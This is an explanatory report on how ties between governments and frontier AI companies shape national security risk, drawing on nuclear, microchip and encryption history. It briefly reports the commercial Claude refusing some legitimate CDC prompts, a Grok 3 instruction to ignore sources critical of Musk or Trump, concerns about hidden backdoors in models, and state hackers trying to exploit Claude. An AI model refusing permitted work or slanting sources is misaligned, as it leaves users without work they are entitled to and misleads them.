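# How Close Ties Between Governments and AI Companies Shape National Security Risk

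## What ties governments and AI companies have, and which risks they affect

A handful of private companies make the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Governments want these models for intelligence work, military planning and scientific research, and they worry about who else might get them. They therefore buy and test the models, invest in the companies that make them, help guard them against spies and sometimes restrict their export. A *tie* is any such standing relationship between a government and an AI company. A single tie can make a country safer in one respect and less safe in another.

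In May 2025, staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. They came with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the model weights of OpenAI's o3, Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. The weights were loaded onto Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. In August, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on a classified network for national security work, such as research on how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

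Under this arrangement, weapons scientists can use a strong model without sending nuclear data to a company's servers, where foreign spies might reach it. But the scientists soon came to rely on a product their own institution could not make. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Keating.

### What each side gains

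The simplest tie is a purchase. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A large buyer can also set terms for how it uses the product. In January 2026, for example, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants governments to use their position as customers to push for safer products.

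Companies also have leverage over governments. *Non-State Entities and National Security* (Kris, 2026) observes that traditional defence contractors depended on sales to the US government and the foreign militaries it approved, whereas today's technology companies earn much of their money from civilians and foreigners and so can turn down government work. They also tend to sell a continuing service, which an army may lose if it falls out with its cloud provider, whereas it would keep any tanks it had already bought.

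Testing shows a government what a model can do before officials rely on it or outsiders get access to it. The side that needs the test less gains leverage over the other. Anthropic needed the Pentagon's approval to support classified projects, and the vetting took 18 months. A company has more leverage when it can choose what to reveal, because the government must then ask it for information. OpenAI declined to disclose the size, training data or training method of GPT-4. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that withholding these details makes outside oversight harder.

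Some governments invest in AI companies. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes both states and private investors investing heavily in companies that develop military or dual-use AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military uses. The US government has reportedly also taken revenue shares and equity stakes in important firms, sometimes with extra rights over how those firms are run. Owning shares gives a government a say in the company and a financial interest in its growth, which creates a conflict of interest if the government also has to regulate it.

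An AI company that fears theft by a foreign state needs its own government's protection, which gives the government most of the leverage in this area. Security specialists rate a laboratory's defences on a scale whose top level, SL-5, would withstand attacks by states with billion-dollar budgets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that a laboratory can reach SL-3 in about a year and SL-4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL-5 requires at least five years and active help from national security agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed that the US government share classified threat intelligence, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). A company that officials regard as essential to security can also ask for favours beyond protection. OpenAI, for example, has argued that AI rules made by individual US states could undermine national security.

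The state's bluntest tool is its power to license exports. An export control legally requires a company to get a licence before passing a technology to foreign countries or persons. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Who Governs the Machine?*, by Fried of the Hudson Institute, recounts that Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government also gained a role in testing models through this restriction, which it lifted within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to government access to future models before release.

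### Four risks

*Misuse* is harmful use of a model, whether by outsiders, a government or the company that made it. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party in which the attackers tried to exploit Claude. As an example of misuse by a state, Singh and Reuel cite reports that Chinese mass surveillance systems, which gather biometric data and monitor social media, use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their example of a company shaping what its users read is Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. An instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation appeared in its reasoning logs. A tie that helps a company catch foreign hackers may do nothing to prevent misuse by the government or the company, and it can give the government a more powerful tool.

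*Dependence* exists when one side cannot quickly replace what the other supplies. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, for command and control, and Musk has limited how Ukraine may use it. Companies can also depend on governments. In early 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the US government banned federal agencies from using the company's products and told military contractors to stop dealing with it. According to *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the evidence showed that these measures "would cripple" the company. Dependence creates a risk of hold-up, in which one side extracts better terms because the other cannot easily leave.

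*Concentration of capability* means that very few companies or states hold a strategically important ability. According to Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, the United States hosts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15 per cent and all other countries together 10 per cent. Froman adds that these figures probably understate China's share. Government purchasing can deepen concentration by favouring one supplier, but it can also spread the work among several. Kris suggests that defence and intelligence agencies design major programmes around several vendors so that no single one has much leverage, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

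The fourth risk is that *rules lag behind capability*. Data brokers already compile and sell records of people's daily routines, and they offer far more data than US intelligence agencies could lawfully collect in other ways. The time analysts needed to read so much material used to limit surveillance. Models can now do much of that work, so this limit weakens even if no law changes. A contract can sometimes fill the gap. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes a ban, added in March, on deliberately tracking Americans through commercially acquired personal data. The ban came sooner than a statute would have, but it covers only the department's use of OpenAI's products.

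### Who controls a model

A company's control over its model depends a good deal on where the weights are. If the company keeps them on servers it manages and customers use the model over a network, it can screen what passes through, change the model, or stop the service. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement works roughly this way. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part. OpenAI also says it does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, where they might steer a weapon. The contract permits use "for all lawful purposes", so OpenAI's confidence that its limits will hold depends heavily on these technical controls.

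Alternatively, a company can hand over a copy of its model. The Pentagon used Claude in this way, and the government did not dispute the account of the arrangement given by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The copy does not change or degrade by itself. Anthropic also cannot update it as a software firm would, and has to train a new model that replaces it completely. Before each replacement goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with baselines and human responses.

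A static copy of a model therefore protects a government from a sudden cut-off, but not from falling behind. Los Alamos should be able to keep running o3 whatever OpenAI decides, but it still depends on OpenAI to supply any better models the company develops.

Classified networks hold secret information and are open only to people with clearance. Who controls an AI model on such a network depends on how the model is supplied. OpenAI's agreement covers classified work through a cloud where the company's safeguards keep running, while the maker of an installed copy has almost no part in its daily use.

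Some restrictions on what a model does are refusals that the company trains into it, and these remain in the weights when a copy leaves the company. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. National security customers get a separate version, Claude Gov, with different safeguards.

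Other restrictions exist only in writing. A usage policy is a company's rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

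The Pentagon objected to installed copies because of what might be hidden inside them. A memorandum of March 2026 warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with concealed biases or backdoors. Government lawyers later argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The models are indeed opaque, but the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so changing suppliers would not remove the problem.

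### Who should decide

Many officials and analysts hold that decisions about national security must not rest with private firms. Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Fried argues that interpreting technical-sounding phrases such as "autonomous weapon" or "human in the loop" requires legal and political judgement, which democracies assign to legislatures, courts and military authorities. Fried adds that if every supplier also has its own restrictions, one operation may satisfy one company's policy and breach another's, and commanders may discover this in the middle of a crisis. Fried also argues that a supplier that can suspend a critical service has power over the state even if it never does so.

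*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues from history that every dual-use technology that seriously altered state power came under government authority in its security uses, with telecommunications as one example. "Every" is too strong, because after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance, as Kris recalls, communications companies resisted government demands for data and adopted encryption that made messages unreadable. A milder version of the argument does not depend on this historical claim. In Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026), companies stay free to innovate while governments keep the final say on defence, under contracts that provide for audits, incident reports and limits on scope.

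Fried's point about suspension is strongest when the company runs the servers and much weaker when the government holds a static copy of the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Anthropic was still able to decline to supply the next model, or to insist on a contract term that a law-abiding department would have to respect. That probably did not amount to a veto over military operations, since everyone involved, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

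The opposing view is that a state with unrestricted use of these models is itself a danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 for firm limits on democratic governments' use of AI, to prevent what he called "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The company's case was partly about reliability. Anthropic did not think that Claude could safely conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and it feared that a model used for surveillance would gather more about Americans than its user intended. The political objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable model, because reliability would make surveillance more effective. Froman asks whether a people can remain sovereign if their government deploys the strongest models "unfettered" in the name of keeping them safe.

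Much of the disagreement depends on how good the law is. An "any lawful use" clause gives citizens the same protection as the law. If the law covers what models can now do, a company's extra restrictions add little and take some authority away from elected officials. But if the law has fallen behind, those restrictions may be the only ones in force, even though the people who wrote them were not elected. Kris, who takes this accountability problem seriously, accepts that a government that rejects limits set by private contract may need stronger limits in public law.

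### Allies as well as adversaries

Disputes like these encourage a view of states and technology firms as rivals for power, which Singh and Reuel found dominant in earlier scholarship. In the framework they propose, a state may strengthen or constrain companies, and a company may strengthen or undermine a state. The European Union constrains firms by threatening fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover under its Digital Services Act. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state by censoring politically sensitive topics and supplying government services. One company can do both. Meta's platforms carried Russian interference in the 2016 US election, but also gave Russians a channel for dissent until Moscow banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

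The framework sorts cases well, but Singh and Reuel concede that it has no metric for gains or losses of power. It also leaves out later shifts in power. They note that a company that helps with state surveillance strengthens the government at first, but the government may come to need the company's technology to govern.

According to Chatham House, AI companies and governments grew closer in 2025, and many commercial firms became willing to explore military uses of their products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for a formal partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies to develop frontier AI. The wartime atomic bomb project went ahead without public debate and gave allies no part in its decisions. By contrast, a partnership that needed funding from foreign governments and private investors would have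 to give them information and clear terms, and their scrutiny could make misuse less likely.

Kris is warier of close alignment because the firms that now matter for security, unlike the old arms makers, also run much of private life, including news, commerce and communication. A government that aligns these firms with its aims gains influence well beyond defence.

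## 1942 to 2013: how states and companies shared earlier dual-use technologies

The United States built the atomic bomb in plants that the government owned and private companies ran. General Leslie Groves, who led the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, had money and legal authority, but nobody had ever made plutonium on an industrial scale. In October 1942 he asked DuPont, an explosives and chemicals company that designed and built its own factories, to take on the whole job of producing it. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, a short official history, he told the executives that no other firm could do it.

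DuPont hesitated. Its engineers reviewed the research for a week and found no assurance that the process would work. The contract that followed put almost all the financial risk on the state, which paid the costs, covered the company against losses and kept any patents. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, so it refused to take a profit and accepted a fee of one dollar. But it insisted on complete control of the work. DuPont built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington State, the largest single construction project of the war.

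The government owned the plants and the plutonium, but it still needed DuPont, which employed the engineers. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford, and it kept to its plan to leave in 1946 despite a plea from the Secretary of War. When the government wanted a new generation of reactors in 1950, it went back to DuPont. The company agreed to consider the work only if it had full responsibility for design, construction and at least the first period of operation, and if President Truman confirmed in writing that the project mattered to national security. It then ran the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina until 1989.

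### A state monopoly and its secrets

After the war Congress wrote this arrangement into law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the sole owner of every plant that could make enough material for a bomb, and of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Private firms could still run the plants under contract, but they had to report on their work, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting any of it. The President decided at least once a year how much material they should make. *The Atomic Energy Commission*, a history of the agency, lists DuPont, Union Carbide and the University of California among the operators of the wartime facilities that the AEC took over in 1947.

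The Act deliberately concentrated the capability in the state. It also created a class of secret called Restricted Data. The definition in the 1954 version of the law, reproduced in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have released. On its face, this definition applies no matter who produces the data, so a company scientist could create a state secret without having seen a government file.

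By then, spies had already passed on the most important secrets. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates the first Soviet report of British and American bomb plans to September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the organisation that ran the project. The secrecy itself also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, who noticed that Britain and the United States had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and an army machinist, David Greenglass, later spied at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. Most of those who passed information to Moscow volunteered out of conviction, so they were hard to catch by watching for bribes.

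The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. That is a substantial gain, but it implies that even perfect security would have extended the American monopoly by only a year or two, since any well-read physicist already understood the underlying science. Security kept German and Japanese spies out of the project but failed against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally with many sympathisers among educated Americans and Britons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Toby Ord's view that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave rival teams close behind.

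### One agency as promoter and regulator

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, although the country had no urgent need for the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to Cold War rivalry. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) called a "nuclear power race". The new law required the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from the reactors' hazards.

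To promote nuclear power, the AEC offered to do research for utilities in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research, and waive the charge for government-owned fuel for seven years. Utilities were still wary, because nuclear plants would cost far more than coal plants and might have a serious accident. The AEC therefore worried that strict rules would scare them off. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" might kill the technology at birth.

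Walker and Wellock explain how the two duties biased the AEC's judgement towards getting reactors built. Congress could check whether reactors were being built, and it was impatient. In 1956 a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself failed only narrowly. Reactor safety was harder to judge, because how safe was safe enough was still a matter of opinion at that stage. Officials found it easier to assume that engineers would settle the safety questions in time than that companies would build the reactors.

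A consortium led by Detroit Edison tested this in January 1956, when it applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than ordinary water-cooled reactors, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard". While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. In August the AEC voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. One of the majority, Harold Vance, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily do this before safety requirements had been met, but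 said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

Congress secured some outside scrutiny of reactors by attaching it to a subsidy. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and the industry wanted the government to cover more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million in government coverage, a figure that Senator Clinton Anderson chose rather arbitrarily. Anderson also used the bill to require the expert panel to publish its reports and the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these requirements but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

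A more serious problem arose once reactors began to sell. Utilities ordered 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew roughly sevenfold. The new reactors were also much larger. Most were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, while engineers had experience only with plants of 200 megawatts or less. In a core that size, if the cooling water escaped, the fuel might melt through the concrete containment building, which was supposed to be the last barrier. Safety now depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water, and these had undergone little testing.

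The AEC had been planning an experimental reactor in Idaho to study such accidents since the early 1960s. But it moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder, which its chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national goal". Preliminary tests finally took place in late 1970 and early 1971, on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break as the original coolant. A real core was 144 inches long and had quite different plumbing, so the tests proved little about real plants. But they did show that engineers' methods for predicting such an accident could be badly wrong.

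The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and even Congress. It was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor at the time, and utilities were pressing it to license plants faster. In June 1971 it published interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. When news of the tests came out, critics demanded that the country stop licensing reactors, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of their doubts. The hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Afterward, the AEC made small but important changes to the rules.

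The same bias affected what the agency was willing to regulate. Nuclear plants discharged warm water that could harm fish. The AEC said the law let it deal only with radiation, and the courts agreed. But the agency also opposed bills that would have let it regulate the warm water unless they held coal and oil plants to the same standard, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive. In July 1971 a federal court held that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

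The AEC's staff did impose safety requirements over the industry's protests, and they assumed the worst probable conditions when judging designs. In 1971 the agency proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100, even though most radiation experts thought critics had exaggerated the danger. By then, the proposal won over few of those critics. A student who had heard a government radiation expert debate one of them said, "Dr. Bond sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government." Because the AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, it could no longer reassure people even when it was probably right.

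As early as 1956, Anderson had asked congressional staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against separation, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted a split. President Ford signed the law creating two successor agencies on 11 October 1974, and they opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over licensing and safety, and the other agency took over development.

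The split dealt with the conflict of interest, so a safety decision was less likely to lose out to a development programme. But the NRC still had to learn how reactors fail. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on.

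### Microchips and the shrinking customer

Private companies owned microchip technology from the start, and the US government influenced it mainly by buying chips. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working integrated circuit, which is several electronic components made from one piece of semiconductor. Texas Instruments knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics, but it had no government money for the work. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, recounts that the army, navy and air force were each paying for their own approach to miniaturisation, and that the integrated circuit fitted none of them. Companies also had some reason to be wary of military involvement. A decade earlier, Bell Labs had feared that officials would classify its new transistor, and told them about it only a week before announcing it to the public.

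Private buyers were sceptical of the new integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its 360 series of computers. The first big orders came from NASA, which announced in 1962 that its Apollo guidance computer would use them, and from the air force, which chose them soon afterwards for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Fairchild, a leading supplier, shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964 alone, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018).

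Slomovic gives these figures for all US shipments of integrated circuits. The government shares up to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Government share | Bought by the federal government ($ million) | All buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

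FedTech repeats a claim that NASA alone bought 60 per cent of the country's integrated circuits in the mid-1960s. The claim can be true only of a short period, because by 1966 all federal agencies together bought 53 per cent.

Besides providing income, these purchases helped chipmakers cut costs. As they produce more, chipmakers throw away fewer faulty chips, and each good one becomes cheaper to make. The government paid high prices for the first batches and ordered enough of them to bring costs down. It paid as work progressed, which helped firms' cash flow, and military users reported in detail on what went wrong. The government also wanted a second company to be able to make each chip, so know-how spread between competitors. Fairchild's Robert Noyce, who had worked out how to manufacture integrated circuits in quantity, wrote that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into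 about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he gave equal weight to the waiting military market, which persuaded suppliers to build factories.

Once chips were cheap, civilians bought them too. Federal purchases of integrated circuits rose almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, yet the government's share fell by nearly two-thirds. In the wider semiconductor industry, which includes single transistors, the government's share also fell, from a peak of 48 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent by 1977.

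The Pentagon had become a difficult customer with a small share of the market. It wanted chips that could withstand unusual temperatures and radiation, it had its own rules for proving their reliability, and it expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, long after civilian buyers had moved to newer ones. In the 1960s companies had accepted these demands because there was hardly anyone else to sell to. By the 1970s they were designing for the civilian market, and the chips in weapons fell further behind the best available. Kris describes technology companies today as being in the same position, able to afford to turn down government work.

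In 1979 the Pentagon tried to regain its influence by funding a research programme for very fast military chips, called VHSIC. The programme began at about $200 million and had cost close to $1 billion by 1988. The Pentagon wanted to spread the technology among defence contractors and keep it out of civilian products, where the Soviet Union might copy it, but the contractors wanted to sell it to civilians and keep it from their rivals. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because of the security restrictions. IBM took part but combined the new technology with its own proprietary designs, which the Pentagon could not force it to share. The chips met their targets, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them, partly because weapons programme managers did not want to risk using something new.

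For the industry's first fifteen years, American chipmakers willingly sold to the government but wanted no interference from it. When Japanese firms later began to take their markets, they lobbied for protection and won a trade agreement with Japan in 1986. They also persuaded the government to put $100 million a year into Sematech, a joint research venture.

Slomovic argues that military and civilian demand for integrated circuits reinforced each other, so it makes little sense to ask what would have happened without the government. Slomovic also considers the argument that the early orders brought the industry forward by a few years at most, since telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed integrated circuits anyway. How much the orders mattered to the industry is less important for the state's leverage, because they gave the Pentagon no lasting claim on the industry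 even if they created all of it.

### Codes, telephone networks and secret access

States have a different relationship with companies that make encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Intelligence agencies have often wanted these companies' products to be weaker than buyers believed.

The most successful known case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF drew on a classified CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had its machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the messages. More than 120 governments bought Crypto AG equipment. The Germans left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

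The operation let American officials follow Egypt's communications with Cairo during the 1978 Camp David peace talks and pass Argentine messages to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War. The CIA history called it the intelligence coup of the century, though the agency was judging its own work. The operation is the strongest evidence that the benefits of secret access can outweigh the harms. The Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, distrusted the company's Western connections and never bought its machines.

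The scheme also depended on deceiving the company's own staff. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the arrangement, and held him for nine months. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality had helped to sell the machines, so the country was embarrassed when a parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993.

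By the 1990s encryption was moving from government offices into ordinary software, and one secretly owned supplier could no longer cover the market. The United States relied partly on export controls, which treated strong encryption as a munition. For years companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore made one version of its browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers, which any foreign intelligence service could also have done.

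The US government largely dropped its limits on exporting strong encryption in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys those limits had required. An attacker on the network could trick a modern browser and one of these websites into using a short key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing, whether the user was American or foreign.

The Clinton administration also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping the government able to decrypt it. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and codebreaking. Two federal offices would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that conversation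 in encrypted form. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with the block. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories pointed out that 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could keep trying until a fake block passed, then use the strong encryption without the government being able to decrypt the call.

Blaze's attack undermined the government's access but left users' privacy intact. Critics worried most that a store of keys to millions of conversations would attract foreign spy services. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy telephones whose keys the US government held. Hardly anyone except the government bought the product, and the plan had failed within a few years.

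A hidden backdoor can avoid that commercial problem as long as nobody finds it. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Encryption needs random numbers for its keys, and anyone who can predict them can read the messages. The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step, the generator multiplies both points by a secret number *s*. It uses *s*Q to produce its output and *s*P to produce the next secret number.

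Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. One output reveals nearly all of *s*Q, so that person can recover the whole point by trying only about 65,000 possibilities. Multiplying the point by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which the generator uses for its next secret number, so that person can then predict every later output. Someone who does not know *d* cannot practically work it out from P and Q. This made the design cleverer than a short key, because it seemed to keep everyone else out.

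In 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that there could be a secret number that would let anyone who had it predict the output of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers for encryption. Companies kept using the method. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents Edward Snowden had taken from the agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had published the standard, then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly putting a flaw in its products.

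The secret number turned out to offer little protection. Juniper Networks, an American company, used the method in its firewalls with its own choice of Q. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced Q with another point. Researchers who studied the change found that whoever had chosen the new point could have decrypted traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper discovered the tampering only in 2015. The intruders did not need to steal the NSA's secret number, if the agency had one, because they could exploit the method's existing weakness by replacing Q.

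PRISM, also revealed in 2013, relied on legal compulsion rather than weakened encryption. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA gave companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo the email addresses or other identifiers of foreigners outside the United States, and the companies had to hand over the matching communications. The first reports suggested that the agency had direct access to company servers, which the companies denied. In July 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, described PRISM as a system of compelled requests.

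The board also gave the best official defence of the programme, reporting that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information collected under section 702. That figure measures how often analysts used the information, some of which might have been available from other sources. But the board was willing to criticise the NSA. Six months earlier, it had reviewed the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and found no case in which that programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

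The companies lost trust abroad. Germany's government said in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American carrier Verizon, citing concerns about surveillance. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the Safe Harbour agreement, which thousands of companies had relied on to move Europeans' personal data to the United States. The financial losses are harder to measure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years, but it based this on an assumed loss of foreign market share.

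Telephone companies have a more open duty to help the state. Since 1994 a US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, has required carriers to build their networks so that police and intelligence agencies can tap a line with a court order. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into the systems that several carriers used for these wiretaps. On 13 November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed part of the story, saying that hackers linked to the Chinese government had stolen customers' call records from several companies and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected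 carriers.

In these findings, officials did not say that the hackers entered through the wiretapping systems. American and allied agencies said in an August 2025 advisory that the hackers had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws in network equipment, which carriers could have fixed. The wiretapping systems seem to have mattered mainly for the information they held. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of tapped lines to learn which of its agents American investigators suspect. Courts had authorised the access for good reasons, but it still concentrated valuable secrets in systems whose safety depended on each carrier's security.

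In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which prevents even the company carrying the messages from reading them. The following month the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The commission withdrew that ruling in November 2025, under new leadership.

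## 2017 to 2025: how the US military came to depend on a few technology companies

By 2017 the Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. That April, Deputy Defence Secretary Robert Work signed the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which set up a team to buy or build software that could review some of the video. The team's first job was to find objects in drone footage for the campaign against Islamic State, starting with 38 classes of object. It was to deliver working software in 90-day sprints.

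Google was an early partner, but thousands of its employees protested against working on warfare, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew its contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Palantir, a data analytics company, soon took over the work. The Pentagon could replace Google fairly easily, probably because the project was only a year old and few units had built their routines around it.

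### Who owns the Maven Smart System

Project Maven's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting software, which puts information from satellites, drones, radar and documents on one map. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and allies, although taxpayers funded its development. The government does own the data that Palantir's software makes usable. When Palantir won a $33 million contract in 2024 to bring in other companies' tools, it described a "government owned, Palantir-operated data environment" (Breaking Defense, 2024).

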